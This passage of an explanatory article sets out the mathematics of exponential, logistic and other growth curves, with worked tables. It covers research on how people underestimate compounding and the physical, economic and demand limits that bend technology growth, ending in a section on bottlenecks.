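# Why exponential growth in technology rarely lasts, and when the growth rate matters more than the starting level

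## What are exponential growth and sigmoid growth?

Exponential growth is an increase by the same percentage in each equal period. Money at compound interest grows this way, as do bacteria in fresh broth, and many measures of technology have done so for years or decades. Sigmoid growth starts almost the same way, then slows and levels off, so its graph looks like a stretched S. Biologists use sigmoid curves for populations that fill their habitat, epidemiologists for the cumulative cases of an outbreak, and market researchers for the spread of a new product. The two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart while the quantity is still small, so people looking at the same figures can disagree about whether a trend will continue.

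### Doubling, growth rates and the logarithmic scale

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years and 1,048,576 after twenty. On a chart with a linear scale, 20 centimetres tall and with the twentieth year at the top, the tenth year is a fifth of a millimetre above the axis, about the thickness of the pen line. The fifteenth year is six millimetres above it. The quantity grows by 100% every year, but nearly the whole rise appears in the last few years, so a reader could easily think that something changed around year sixteen.

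A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much height as the step from 10 to 100. Each doubling therefore adds the same height, say one centimetre, and exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. If the line bends downward, growth is slowing in percentage terms, even though the yearly increase in units may still be growing. The scale can also make large shortfalls look small, because a quantity that falls to half its trend sits only one centimetre below the line.

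The growth rate is the percentage or multiple by which a quantity rises per year. There is also a continuous version, r, which treats growth as if a bank added interest at every instant. With a starting level x₀, exponential growth then follows

x(t) = x₀ · e^(rt)

where t is time in years and e is the constant 2.718. An annual growth rate g converts to the continuous one by r = ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm. The doubling time, meaning the time the quantity takes to double at its current growth rate, is

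doubling time = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

The rule of 70 is a mental shortcut that estimates doubling time in years by dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate. A quantity growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing 7% a year doubles in about ten. The rule is inaccurate at high rates. At 100% a year, it gives a doubling time of 0.7 years, but the correct answer is one year. The exact formula is safer for anything that doubles within a year or two. For a quantity that triples annually, it gives a doubling time of about seven and a half months.

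### Stocks and flows

Two people can quote different growth rates for the same technology because one is measuring a stock and the other a flow. For solar panels, the stock is the total number on roofs, and the flow is the number installed each year. Suppose there are 100 panels and installers add ten a year. The stock grows by 10% in the first year but by only 5% a year once it reaches 200, even though the flow hasn't changed. If the stock instead starts at zero and the flow doubles each year (1, 2, 4, 8), the stock goes 1, 3, 7, 15 and soon roughly doubles each year too.

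When the flow stops growing, the stock keeps rising by a constant amount per year. When the flow rises, peaks and falls back to zero, the stock traces a sigmoid. The flow's peak is the stock's inflection point, when the yearly increase is largest and begins to shrink. The number of machines in use can therefore reach a record while sales are falling. Oil forecasters have long relied on this relation between flow and stock. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that the bell-shaped curve of yearly production, made famous by the American geologist M. King Hubbert, is the slope of an assumed sigmoid for all the oil extracted so far.

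### Linear, exponential, hyperbolic

Types of growth differ in how a quantity's rate of increase, dx/dt, depends on its current size, x. In linear growth, dx/dt is constant. In exponential growth, dx/dt = r x, where r is constant, so a quantity three times as large grows three times as fast, and the percentage growth rate stays the same.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size. The simplest case is dx/dt = a x². With a starting level of 1 and a = 0.1, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third a year and a quarter, and the formula reaches infinity at year ten. No real quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic trend has to break before the date when its formula does. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to historical world population, and it reached infinity in November 2026. World population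 was a little over eight billion when that month passed, and its growth rate has been falling since the 1960s.

### The logistic curve

The mathematics of levelling off came out of an argument about population. In *An Essay on The Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Malthus argued that an unchecked population grows in a geometrical ratio, an older term for exponential growth, while food grows only in an arithmetical ratio, or linearly. Malthus described the growth in numbers but the checks on it only in words, as Delmas (2004) points out in *Pierre-François Verhulst et la loi logistique de la population*. The Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet objected that nobody had stated the law by which the checks act, and asked his pupil, the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, to investigate. Delmas reads Verhulst's curve as an attempt to finish what Malthus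 had begun, although textbooks often contrast it with Malthus's curve. The way Verhulst built the curve fits Delmas's reading.

Verhulst started from exponential growth, r x, and subtracted a term for resistance. Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, recounts that Verhulst tried several forms for this term. If the resistance grows with the square of the population, the increase is r x − (r/L) x², which rearranges to

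dx/dt = r x (1 − x/L)

This is the logistic equation. Verhulst published it in 1838 and gave the curve its name in 1845, without explaining the choice of word.

Here x is the size of the quantity, r is the growth rate it would have without any limit, and L is the ceiling at which the curve flattens out. The fraction x/L is the share of the ceiling already used up, so the bracket, 1 − x/L, is the share still free. While x is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is close to that of exponential growth. The growth rate falls to half of r when x reaches half the ceiling, and to zero at the ceiling. Anything that reduces the growth rate as the quantity grows is called damping, and the bracket is the only source of damping in the logistic equation.

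The yearly increase is the growth rate times the size, and for a while the size rises faster than the rate falls. The product is largest at exactly half the ceiling, where it equals rL/4. That is the inflection point. The solution of the equation is

x(t) = L / (1 + ((L − x₀)/x₀) · e^(−rt))

and the inflection point comes at t = ln((L − x₀)/x₀) / r.

The table compares a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 to an exponential curve. Both start at 1 with r = 0.7 a year, so both initially double in just under a year.

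| Year | Pure exponential | Logistic | Logistic lower by | Growth rate of the logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.3% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 16.4 | 16.2 | 1.5% | 0.69 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 62.6 | 6% | 0.66 |
| 8 | 270 | 213 | 21% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1,097 | 523 | 52% | 0.33 |
| 12 | 4,447 | 817 | 82% | 0.13 |
| 14 | 18,034 | 948 | 95% | 0.04 |

After six years, the quantity has multiplied more than sixtyfold and is only 6% below the exponential, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. The inflection point comes at year 9.9, and by year fourteen the exponential is nineteen times the sigmoid's value. Raising the ceiling L from 1,000 to 10,000 would delay the inflection point only to year 13.2.

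On a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve rises in a straight line and then levels off. Kleidon, Lesch and Conser (2025), in *Electricity in international comparison*, remove the bend by plotting the ratio x/(L − x), where x is the current level and L is the ceiling. For a logistic curve, this ratio grows exponentially throughout, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They applied this method to the share of solar and wind power in electricity generation from 2000 to 2024 and found roughly straight lines for Germany, the European Union, the United States, China and India.

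The German line is the most informative of these because solar and wind overtook fossil fuels there in 2024, so the damping should be large by now. Where the share is still small, x/(L − x) nearly equals x/L, so a straight line shows exponential growth but doesn't test the damping. The method also needs a value for L. Kleidon and colleagues use total electricity consumption, which is a natural choice for a share, but the equation doesn't rule out growth stopping at a lower level. For a quantity with no natural 100%, the forecaster has to choose the ceiling.

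### Other sigmoids

The logistic curve is symmetrical: it slows down after the inflection point just as it sped up before it. This follows from the assumption that damping increases in a straight line with size, which Verhulst chose for its simplicity and which real processes need not obey. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, name the logistic and the Gompertz curve as the two sigmoids that technology forecasters use most. The Gompertz curve has the formula

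x(t) = L · e^(−a·e^(−bt))

where a and b are constants that set its position and its steepness. Its inflection point lies at about 37% of the ceiling, so it has a short rise and a long, slow approach to the top. Its growth rate also declines from the very start, by the same proportion in each period, and its graph on a logarithmic scale therefore has no truly straight stretch.

The choice between a logistic and a Gompertz curve changes the ceiling a forecaster predicts. Suppose a quantity stands at 368 when its yearly increase peaks. The ceiling is twice that, 736, if the curve is logistic, and 1,000 if it is a Gompertz curve.

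### That a trend ends, and when

One gram of anything that doubled every year would outweigh the Earth in the ninety-third year. Such arguments make it nearly certain that exponential growth in any physical quantity will end. They are somewhat weaker for a price or a test score, which has no mass, though improving either still takes labour, money and energy. They also don't show whether the doubling will stop in year ten or year eighty. Estimating the date and the ceiling takes evidence about what slows the growth.

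Verhulst was right that population growth would level off but wrong about the level. He fitted a logistic curve to the Belgian population of 1815, 1830 and 1845 and obtained a ceiling of 6.6 million. In 1847 he used a different damping term, which raised the ceiling to 9.5 million. When Cramer wrote in 2003, Belgium had 10.2 million inhabitants. Forecasters have had similar trouble with oil. The amount in the ground is finite, and in 1956 Hubbert expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues collected many later forecasts of an imminent peak, which failed one after another as production kept rising.

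## Why does the growth rate come to matter more than the starting level?

In the formula for exponential growth, x(t) = x₀ · e^(rt), the starting level x₀ multiplies the result, while the growth rate r multiplies time in the exponent. Doubling the starting level doubles the result at every date, but doubling the growth rate squares the factor by which the quantity has grown, so a tenfold rise becomes a hundredfold one and a thousandfold rise becomes a millionfold one. Given enough time, a quantity with a higher growth rate therefore overtakes one that started at a higher level. How long this takes depends on the initial gap and the difference in growth rates, and growth may slow down first.

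### How long it takes to reach a threshold

Many forecasts concern the date at which something will reach a given size, such as the day an epidemic fills the hospitals. Call that size the threshold, M, and the waiting time T. Setting x₀ · e^(rT) equal to M and taking logarithms gives

T = ln(M/x₀) / r

Suppose the threshold is 1,000 times today's level. A quantity that doubles every year (r = 0.693) reaches it in ln 1,000 / 0.693, or about ten years. Starting ten times lower adds ln 10 / 0.693, or 3.3 years. If the quantity starts at the original level but doubles only every two years, it takes about 20 years. A lower start would cause the same ten-year delay only if it were a thousand times lower.

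The growth rate matters more for distant thresholds because slower growth adds a delay proportional to the time the threshold would otherwise take to reach, while a lower start adds a fixed delay. A technology that doubles every year takes 20 years to reach a million times today's level. Starting ten times lower adds 3.3 years, while halving the growth rate, so that it doubles every two years, adds 20. If the threshold is only twice today's level, the lower start still adds 3.3 years but halving the rate adds just one. The two delays are equal when the threshold is ten times today's level. In general, starting k times lower adds a longer delay than halving the growth rate only if the threshold is less than k times today's level.

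Measurement errors follow the same pattern. If a forecaster gets today's level wrong by a factor of two, the predicted date for reaching a threshold is off by one doubling time, whether the threshold is five years away or fifty. But an error in the growth rate shifts the date more the further away the threshold is. Overestimating the rate by a tenth makes the predicted date about a year too early for a threshold ten years away, and four and a half years too early for one fifty years away.

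### Compounding over generations

Growth of 1% a year and growth of 3% a year are hard to tell apart from one year to the next. If two quantities start out equal and grow at these rates, the faster one is 2% ahead after one year, 63% ahead after 25 years, and seven times as large as the other after a century. The table shows what a quantity starting at 1 becomes at four steady rates.

| Annual growth | 25 years | 50 years | 75 years | 100 years |
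|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.28 | 1.64 | 2.11 | 2.7 |
| 2% | 1.64 | 2.69 | 4.42 | 7.2 |
| 3% | 2.09 | 4.38 | 9.18 | 19 |
| 7% | 5.4 | 29 | 160 | 868 |

Within each row, the quantity grows by a constant factor every generation, 1.28 in the top row and 5.4 in the bottom one. At 1% a year, a quantity would take 680 years to grow as much as it does in a century at 7%. Most of the 868-fold increase at 7% comes from growth on earlier growth. If a bank paid 7% a year on only the original deposit, 1 would become 8 over the century.

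### When a smaller quantity overtakes a larger one

If one quantity is k times smaller than another but grows faster, it catches up after

t = ln k / (r₂ − r₁)

where r₂ is the faster continuous rate and r₁ the slower one. Take a quantity 100 times smaller than its rival that grows at 3% a year against the rival's 1%. It draws level after about 235 years. For most of that time the starting level looks decisive: after a century the smaller quantity is still 14 times smaller, and after two centuries it is about half the size. At 300 years it is more than three and a half times as large.

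At higher growth rates, the same thing happens within a career. A quantity that doubles every year catches up with one that starts 100 times larger but doubles every two years after a little over 13 years.

The formula depends on the difference between the growth rates, so a quantity that grows only slightly faster takes very long to catch up, and two quantities that grow equally fast keep the same ratio forever. The difference also has to last. If the 3% growth in the example drops to 1% after a century, the smaller quantity stays 14 times smaller from then on. The smaller quantity also needs room to grow, because it catches up only when it reaches about a thousand times its starting size, or roughly ten times its rival's starting size. If a ceiling stops it below that level while the rival keeps growing, it never overtakes.

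### When nobody knows the growth rate

Forecasters seldom know a long-run growth rate to within a percentage point, and compounding the average of the possible rates understates the average outcome. Suppose 1% and 3% a year are equally likely. Over a century, the starting level would be multiplied by 2.7 or 19. The average of these is 11, which is what steady growth of 2.4% would produce, whereas compounding the average rate of 2% gives only 7.2. Over three centuries, the average outcome matches steady growth of about 2.8%, because the faster case accounts for more than 99% of it. This equivalent rate approaches 3% as the forecast extends further ahead.

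The economist Martin Weitzman made the corresponding argument about discount rates, the yearly percentages by which economists shrink future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) considers several scenarios, each with its own probability and long-run interest rate r. A dollar received at time t is worth e^(−rt) dollars today, a number called the discount factor. Weitzman's main point is that one should average these factors across the scenarios, rather than the rates. As t grows, the factors of the high-rate scenarios shrink towards zero much faster than the factor of the lowest-rate scenario, so the lowest-rate scenario eventually accounts for nearly the whole average.

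If the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, a dollar a century from now is worth an average of 21 cents today, compared with 14 cents at a flat 2%. The single rate that gives the same value as this average is about 1.6% over one century and 1.2% over three. As with growth, the largest term comes to dominate the sum, but the exponent in discounting is negative, so that term is the one with the lowest rate rather than the highest. The British and French governments have applied this idea by adopting discount rates that decline with the time horizon. *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) credits Weitzman with developing the approach.

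Both versions assume that once a rate turns out high or low, it stays that way. If a coin toss chose between 1% and 3% every year, good and bad years would largely cancel, and the average outcome after a century would be 7.2, the same as at a steady 2%. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) states the same condition explicitly for interest rates, which must be both uncertain and highly correlated over time. The paper's two centuries of data on American interest rates were not enough to show whether rates wander freely or return to an average. If they return very slowly, Weitzman expects the result to hold approximately for centuries but fail over millennia.

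In the example, the average is an elevenfold rise, but the quantity actually grows either 2.7-fold or 19-fold. An average is useful for adding up expected costs, but much less useful for predicting what will probably happen. Far enough ahead, it depends mostly on the fastest case, even if that case is unlikely. If there is a one in ten chance of 3% growth and a nine in ten chance of 1%, the fast case supplies 44% of the average after one century and 98% after three. The long-run average therefore depends heavily on the probability of an extreme rate, which is the forecaster's least certain judgement.

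Uncertainty about the growth rate raises the expected size at a given date, but it also delays the expected date of reaching a given size. A thousandfold rise takes 694 years at 1% growth and 234 years at 3%, so if both rates are equally likely, the expected wait is 464 years, compared with 349 years at 2%. A ceiling weakens the effect on expected size, because the fast case reaches the ceiling first and then stops raising the average.

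### Starting level, growth rate and ceiling

The logistic equation from the previous section contains all three of these parameters, so we can use it to compare their effects fairly. The table uses the same curve as before, with a starting level of 1, a ceiling of 1,000 and r = 0.7 a year. It shows the factor by which the quantity changes when one parameter doubles and the other two stay the same.

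| Time from the start | Starting level doubled | Growth rate doubled | Ceiling doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 years | 1.9 | 16 | 1.0 |
| 10 years | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 20 years | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

For the first year, which is about one doubling time, the starting level matters most. Someone planning next month's hospital beds needs an accurate count of today's patients more than an exact growth rate. By year five, the growth rate matters far more than the starting level or the ceiling. Around year ten, near the inflection point, all three matter to a similar degree, which is one reason forecasts for that part of the curve go wrong so easily. By year twenty, only the ceiling makes a difference.

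At that stage the growth rate still determines when the quantity arrived. The original curve reaches 90% of its ceiling after 13 years. Doubling the growth rate cuts that to six and a half years, while doubling the starting level cuts it only to 12. The growth rate therefore matters a great deal to anyone who has to prepare for the arrival, but it doesn't affect the final size.

The growth rate therefore matters more than the starting level only during a middle period, whose length varies a great deal. This period begins once the faster-growing quantity has had time to make up the difference in starting levels, and ends when damping sets in. A quantity that starts at a thousandth of its ceiling, as here, has room for about ten doublings. One that already stands at a third of its ceiling has hardly any middle period, so its growth rate is a poor guide to its future size. In the 235-year example,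 the middle period begins so late that the starting level is the better guide for anyone now alive.

### How people underestimate compounding

People usually underestimate exponential growth when they judge it by intuition, an error that psychologists and economists call exponential growth bias. In the legend about the inventor of chess, a ruler makes this error. The inventor asks him for one grain of rice on the first square and twice as many on each square as on the one before, and the ruler agrees before learning that the total exceeds the kingdom's whole store.

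William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what was probably the first experiment on the subject in 1975. They showed participants exponentially growing figures for pollution and asked for an intuitive estimate of a later value. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that in one such experiment, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it. According to Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, people continued the series as if it grew exponentially, but with far too small an exponent, typically less than a fifth of the true one. Someone who used a fifth of the exponent would expect a quantity that doubles every year to grow fourfold in ten years, when it actually grows 1,024-fold. Showing people more of the series did not help. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in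 *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found much smaller errors when the series was inverted so that it fell, and about a quarter of participants answered correctly when they saw numbers.

Those experiments used invented figures and gave people little reason to try hard. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to questions about the value of financial assets. Participants answered online and could use calculators or ask friends. Levy and Tasoff described each person by an accuracy α. For an annual interest rate i, that person perceives 1 dollar as growing after t years to

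(1 + αi)^t + (1 − α) · i · t

The formula gives correct compound growth when α = 1 and simple interest when α = 0. About a third of the sample had an α of zero, the median was 0.6, and 96% were below 1. For a century of growth at 7%, the formula gives an eightfold rise for people with an α of zero and a 64-fold rise for the median person, while the true rise is 868-fold. The 96% probably slightly overstates how common the bias is, since it includes people who were only slightly off and Levy and Tasoff found considerable measurement error in α. It is harder to explain away the third of the sample who ignored compounding altogether, even with money at stake and a calculator within reach.

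In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) studied whether such errors affect real decisions, using American household surveys from 1977 and 1983. The 1983 interviewers asked people to imagine buying $1,000 worth of furniture in 12 monthly instalments, then to estimate the total they would pay and the interest rate this implied. The most common total was $1,200, according to Stango and Zinman's earlier paper, *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*. That looks like 20% interest but is really about 35%, because the buyer pays off the debt month by month and on average owes only around half of it. More than 99% of the errors were underestimates of the rate. The 2009 paper found that households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households.

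The furniture question takes several steps of arithmetic, and people may have named an interest rate they had seen advertised, so it is a rough measure of the bias. Levy and Tasoff make this criticism themselves, but their more direct measure gave a similar result. Among people of similar income, education and age, those who were fully accurate had accumulated 55–90% more assets than those who were fully biased. Both findings are correlations, and people who pay attention to money may both learn to compound and save more, without one causing the other.

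The most useful experiment for anyone who has to present a forecast is in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020). In March 2020, with Swiss schools and shops closed by the pandemic, Schonger and Sele asked 459 university students from non-technical subjects about a country with 974 infections. Cases grew by 26% a day, or by 9% with countermeasures such as social distancing. The students answered without calculators. Schonger and Sele randomly varied two things: whether students saw a daily growth rate or a doubling time, and whether they estimated the number of cases after 30 days or the time until the country reached a million cases.

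| Question, at the faster growth | Correct answer | Median answer, given the growth rate | Median answer, given the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 30 |

When students estimated the number of cases, 90% of those given the growth rate guessed too low, as did 67% of those given the doubling time. When the question asked for the time to a threshold, the median student correctly answered 30 days. Students did nearly as well at the slower growth rate, where the correct answer was 80 days and the medians were 90 and 80, which suggests they weren't simply guessing a month. Individual answers varied widely. The countermeasures would have prevented about 986,000 infections in 30 days, but the median student who saw growth rates estimated 8,600. When asked how much time the countermeasures would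 gain, students who saw growth rates gave a median of 60 days, and those who saw doubling times gave a median of 50, which is correct. Knowing about the bias did little to prevent it. In the groups that estimated case numbers, more than four in five students expected the *other* participants to guess too low, yet most did so themselves.

The threshold formula can also be checked against this scenario. The slower growth rate delays the millionth case by 50 days, while starting with 97 infections instead of 974, at the original rate, would delay it by 10 days.

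Other attempts to correct the bias have had mixed results. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) told some American participants that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine a constant pace. These participants' estimates then followed the true curve more closely than a control group's. Levy and Tasoff tried a graphical aid, but it had no effect. The scale of a chart does seem to matter. The 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) underestimated growth most on linear scales and came close to the right values on logarithmic ones. Noise in the data matters too. When Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, they extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential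 ones.

Most exponential trends eventually level off, so it is sensible to expect a rising series to slow down. That expectation, learned from experience, could explain some of the low guesses when an experimenter shows a series and leaves its future open. It cannot explain mistakes about compound interest at a stated rate, or about an epidemic stated to grow by 26% every day. It also cannot explain how low the guesses are. The logistic curve in the previous section had barely slowed after six years and a sixtyfold rise, while a person using a fifth of the true exponent would have expected it to little more than double.

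## Which physical and economic limits bend growth curves?

The logistic equation slows growth with a single term, 1 − x/L, whatever the ceiling L represents. L could be the number of people who can catch a disease, the efficiency that thermodynamics allows an engine, or the size of a market or budget. But some real limits slow growth gradually, some have almost no effect until shortly before growth stops, and some lead to a decline.

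### Finite populations and finite stocks

An epidemic runs out of people who can still catch the disease. Once half the population is immune, about half of an infected person's contacts can't pass the infection on, so each case leads to half as many new ones. Each infection slows the spread a little more, so the cumulative number of cases levels off gradually.

Some limits on growth rise over time. Kleidon and colleagues used total electricity generation as the ceiling for solar and wind power. In China, that total rose from just over 1,000 terawatt-hours a year in 2000 to over 10,000 in 2024. This left far more room for solar and wind, which delays the slowdown in their growth.

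A mineral deposit is a stock that never refills. If the deposit holds S tonnes, current use is Q tonnes a year and use grows at a continuous rate r, the deposit lasts

T = ln(1 + rS/Q) / r

years. A deposit that would last 1,000 years at today's rate of use lasts only 114 years if use grows by 3% a year. Finding a second deposit of the same size adds just 23 years. In this simple case the bend is as abrupt as possible, because use grows by 3% a year right up to the end and then stops.

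Mining companies usually extract the richest and most accessible ore first. Costs then rise while plenty of ore is still in the ground, so buyers use less or switch to other materials. Yearly extraction therefore tends to peak and then decline over many years, though the oil forecasts mentioned earlier show how hard it is to predict when the peak will come.

### The performance limits of a device

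A device has less room to improve as it gets closer to its theoretical best. For an engine that turns heat into work, the highest possible efficiency is

η = 1 − T_C/T_H

where T_H is the temperature of the heat source and T_C that of the surroundings, both in kelvin. With steam at 600°C and surroundings at 27°C, no engine can turn more than 66% of the heat into work. Solar cells have their own limit. In 1961 the physicists William Shockley and Hans Queisser worked out the maximum for a cell with a single light-absorbing junction, which is about a third of the energy in sunlight. If such a cell started at 25% and its efficiency rose by 3% of its current value each year, it would reach the limit in less than ten years.

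Growth usually slows gradually because engineers fix the largest losses first, and each remaining fix offers a smaller gain. Companies can delay the slowdown by spending more on research. A new design can also have a higher limit. For example, solar cells that stack several junctions can exceed the efficiency limit of single-junction cells. Total output can keep growing even after individual devices stop improving, because companies can build more of them.

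### Energy and waste heat

*Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post by the physicist Tom Murphy on the blog Do the Math, calculates what would happen if total energy use kept growing. American energy use had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. Murphy assumes the lower rate of 2.3%, which makes energy use rise tenfold each century, and starts from a world total of 12 terawatts. Covering all the world's land with 20%-efficient solar panels would supply about 7,000 terawatts, roughly 600 times the starting level. At 2.3% a year, energy use would reach that level in under 280 years.

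A new energy source such as nuclear fusion could supply more than this, but almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and to radiate more it has to become warmer. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give the warming as

ΔT = T₀ · [(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

T₀ is the Earth's present average temperature, 288 kelvin (15°C), and Q is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. The table applies this formula to Murphy's growth rate, starting from 18 terawatts, the more recent figure in UC San Diego's *Outer limits diminishing resources*, an article about Murphy's later work.

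| Years from the start | Energy use (terawatts) | Waste heat (watts per m²) | Warming from waste heat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.035 | 0.01°C |
| 100 | 180 | 0.35 | 0.1°C |
| 200 | 1,800 | 3.5 | 1.1°C |
| 300 | 18,000 | 35 | 10°C |
| 400 | 180,000 | 353 | 74°C |

The average surface temperature reaches the boiling point of water after about 409 years. Murphy himself gives a figure of about 400 years in the dialogue *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, republished by Resilience. When the economist suggests beaming the heat away, the physicist answers that lasers and radio waves carry high-grade energy, whereas waste heat is thermal.

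Waste heat has little effect for the first two centuries of growth in energy use, then becomes a severe problem within a few generations. Balbi and Lingam estimate that 6°C of warming might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide, and that at 42°C the planet could start to lose its water. At Murphy's growth rate, waste heat would warm the planet by 6°C after about 276 years and by 42°C 93 years later.

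If greater efficiency cut the waste heat from every use of energy to a tenth, each row of the table would just come a century later. Solar power adds less heat than other sources because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Balbi and Lingam estimate that it cuts the extra heat to 30% at best, which would add a delay of about 50 years. The total sunlight reaching Earth also limits how much solar power people can use, unless they collect more in space.

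Balbi and Lingam also calculate that at a slower growth rate in energy use of 1% a year, an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth, even if it starts out as cold as it can be while still having liquid water. The result comes from a simple energy balance rather than a full climate model, but a tenfold error in the heat would shift the date by only about 230 years at that growth rate. Balbi and Lingam see three possible outcomes: the species drives itself to extinction, stops increasing its energy use, or moves energy-intensive activities into space.

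These calculations show that energy use on Earth can't keep growing exponentially for many more centuries. They don't predict when growth will slow, and Murphy calls the extrapolation's assumptions "deeply flawed". American energy use has already fallen below its old exponential trend, as Do the Math's *Personal Energy Cubes* notes, long before waste heat could have caused the slowdown.

### Can economic value grow without energy?

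Economists often reply that the economy can keep growing even if energy use doesn't. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, measures what people pay for goods and services. A better medicine or film can be worth more without taking more energy to produce, and no law of physics sets a minimum energy per dollar of value.

If output grew by 2% a year while energy use stayed constant, energy per unit of output would have to fall to a seventh of today's level after one century and to about a twenty-thousandth after five. A sevenfold fall is plausible, since energy per unit of output has fallen by 1–2% a year worldwide for decades. A twenty-thousandfold fall is much harder to believe, because nearly everything of value would have to come from activities that use almost no energy, and people would still need food, warmth and transport. If nothing could replace these,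 their prices would rise relative to everything else and they would take up a growing share of spending.

The reply therefore holds for a century or two, but after that it depends on how far people can replace things that need energy with other things. Neither waste heat nor the limit on substitution matters much for a forecast of the next few decades.

### Saturation of demand

Growth can also end because everyone who wants a product already has it. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches studied how American farmers adopted a new, higher-yielding seed. He fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in each region, then compared when adoption began, how fast it spread and where it levelled off. Iowa's farmers switched within a few years and ended up planting hybrid seed on almost all their corn land. Farmers in the South started later and switched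 more slowly, and adoption there levelled off at a lower share.

Griliches attributed most of these differences to profit. Farmers whose land already gave high yields gained more from the new seed, and seed companies first bred varieties for the regions where they could sell the most. Profit influenced both the growth rate and the ceiling, so a better or cheaper product could have raised either.

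The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the standard model of how a new product spreads in 1969 and fitted it to the sales of 11 consumer durables, including refrigerators and steam irons. If M people will eventually buy the product and N have done so already, then

dN/dt = (p + q · N/M) · (M − N)

The second bracket is the number of people who haven't bought yet, and the first is the rate at which they buy. The coefficient of innovation, p, describes purchases that don't depend on other buyers, such as those prompted by advertising. The coefficient of imitation, q, describes the influence of people who already own the product. Vitanov and Ausloos (2012), in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion*, list separate models for mass media, word of mouth and both together, and Bass's equation combines the two. If p is zero, it becomes the logistic equation.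 If q is zero, there is no S-shape, because sales decline from the first day.

With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, typical values for consumer goods, sales start at 3% of the eventual market per year and peak at 11% after about six years, when 46% of the eventual buyers own the product. Over the next six years or so, the number of owners levels off gradually, but sales fall by almost three quarters, back to 3%. Replacement purchases soften the fall. If the product lasts ten years, sales eventually settle at about 10% of the market per year, compared with about 3% if it lasts thirty.

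### Budget limits

If spending on something grows faster than the economy, it takes up a growing share of output, and that share can't exceed 100%. Suppose a cost equals 0.5% of output and grows by 50% a year while the economy grows by 3%. Its share is then multiplied by 1.5/1.03, or about 1.46, each year. With a starting share of s₀, it would reach the whole of output after

ln(1/s₀) / ln(1.5/1.03) = ln 200 / 0.376 ≈ 14 years

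The share is 3.3% after five years, 10% after eight and 45% after twelve. Halving the starting share would postpone the limit by less than two years. Even if the economy grew by 15% a year, the limit would arrive only about six years later.

Spending growth has to slow well before year fourteen, because people need most of their income for other things and investors want a return. If the highest share anyone will finance is 5%, spending reaches that limit after about six years, and its growth rate then has to fall from 50% to the economy's 3%. Investors can cut back gradually, but the fall can be abrupt if they all lose confidence at once.

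Budgets limit spending, so the quantity bought can keep growing if prices fall. If each year spending grows by 3% and the price per unit falls by 30%, the quantity bought grows by 47% a year.

Estimates of the share of output the world can afford to invest in AI vary widely. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes GATE, an economic model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI. In GATE, the optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, because full automation could earn much of the roughly $50 trillion the world pays in wages each year. Allowing for investors' uncertainty and for benefits that AI companies can't capture lowers the share only to about 15%. Real investment was far lower, and Potlogea and Ho aren't sure whether investors are missing an enormous opportunity or the model leaves out something investors can see.

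### Bottlenecks

Most products need several inputs, and output can't grow for long without the slowest of them. Take a service that consists of two tasks, A and B, which both start at 1 and at first account for half the cost each. The first grows by 30% a year and the second by 1%. Suppose output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

| Year | Fast task (A) | Slow task (B) | Output (Y) | Growth of output over the next year |
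|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13.7% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.05 | 1.64 | 6.2% |
| 10 | 13.8 | 1.10 | 2.05 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 190 | 1.22 | 2.42 | 1.1% |

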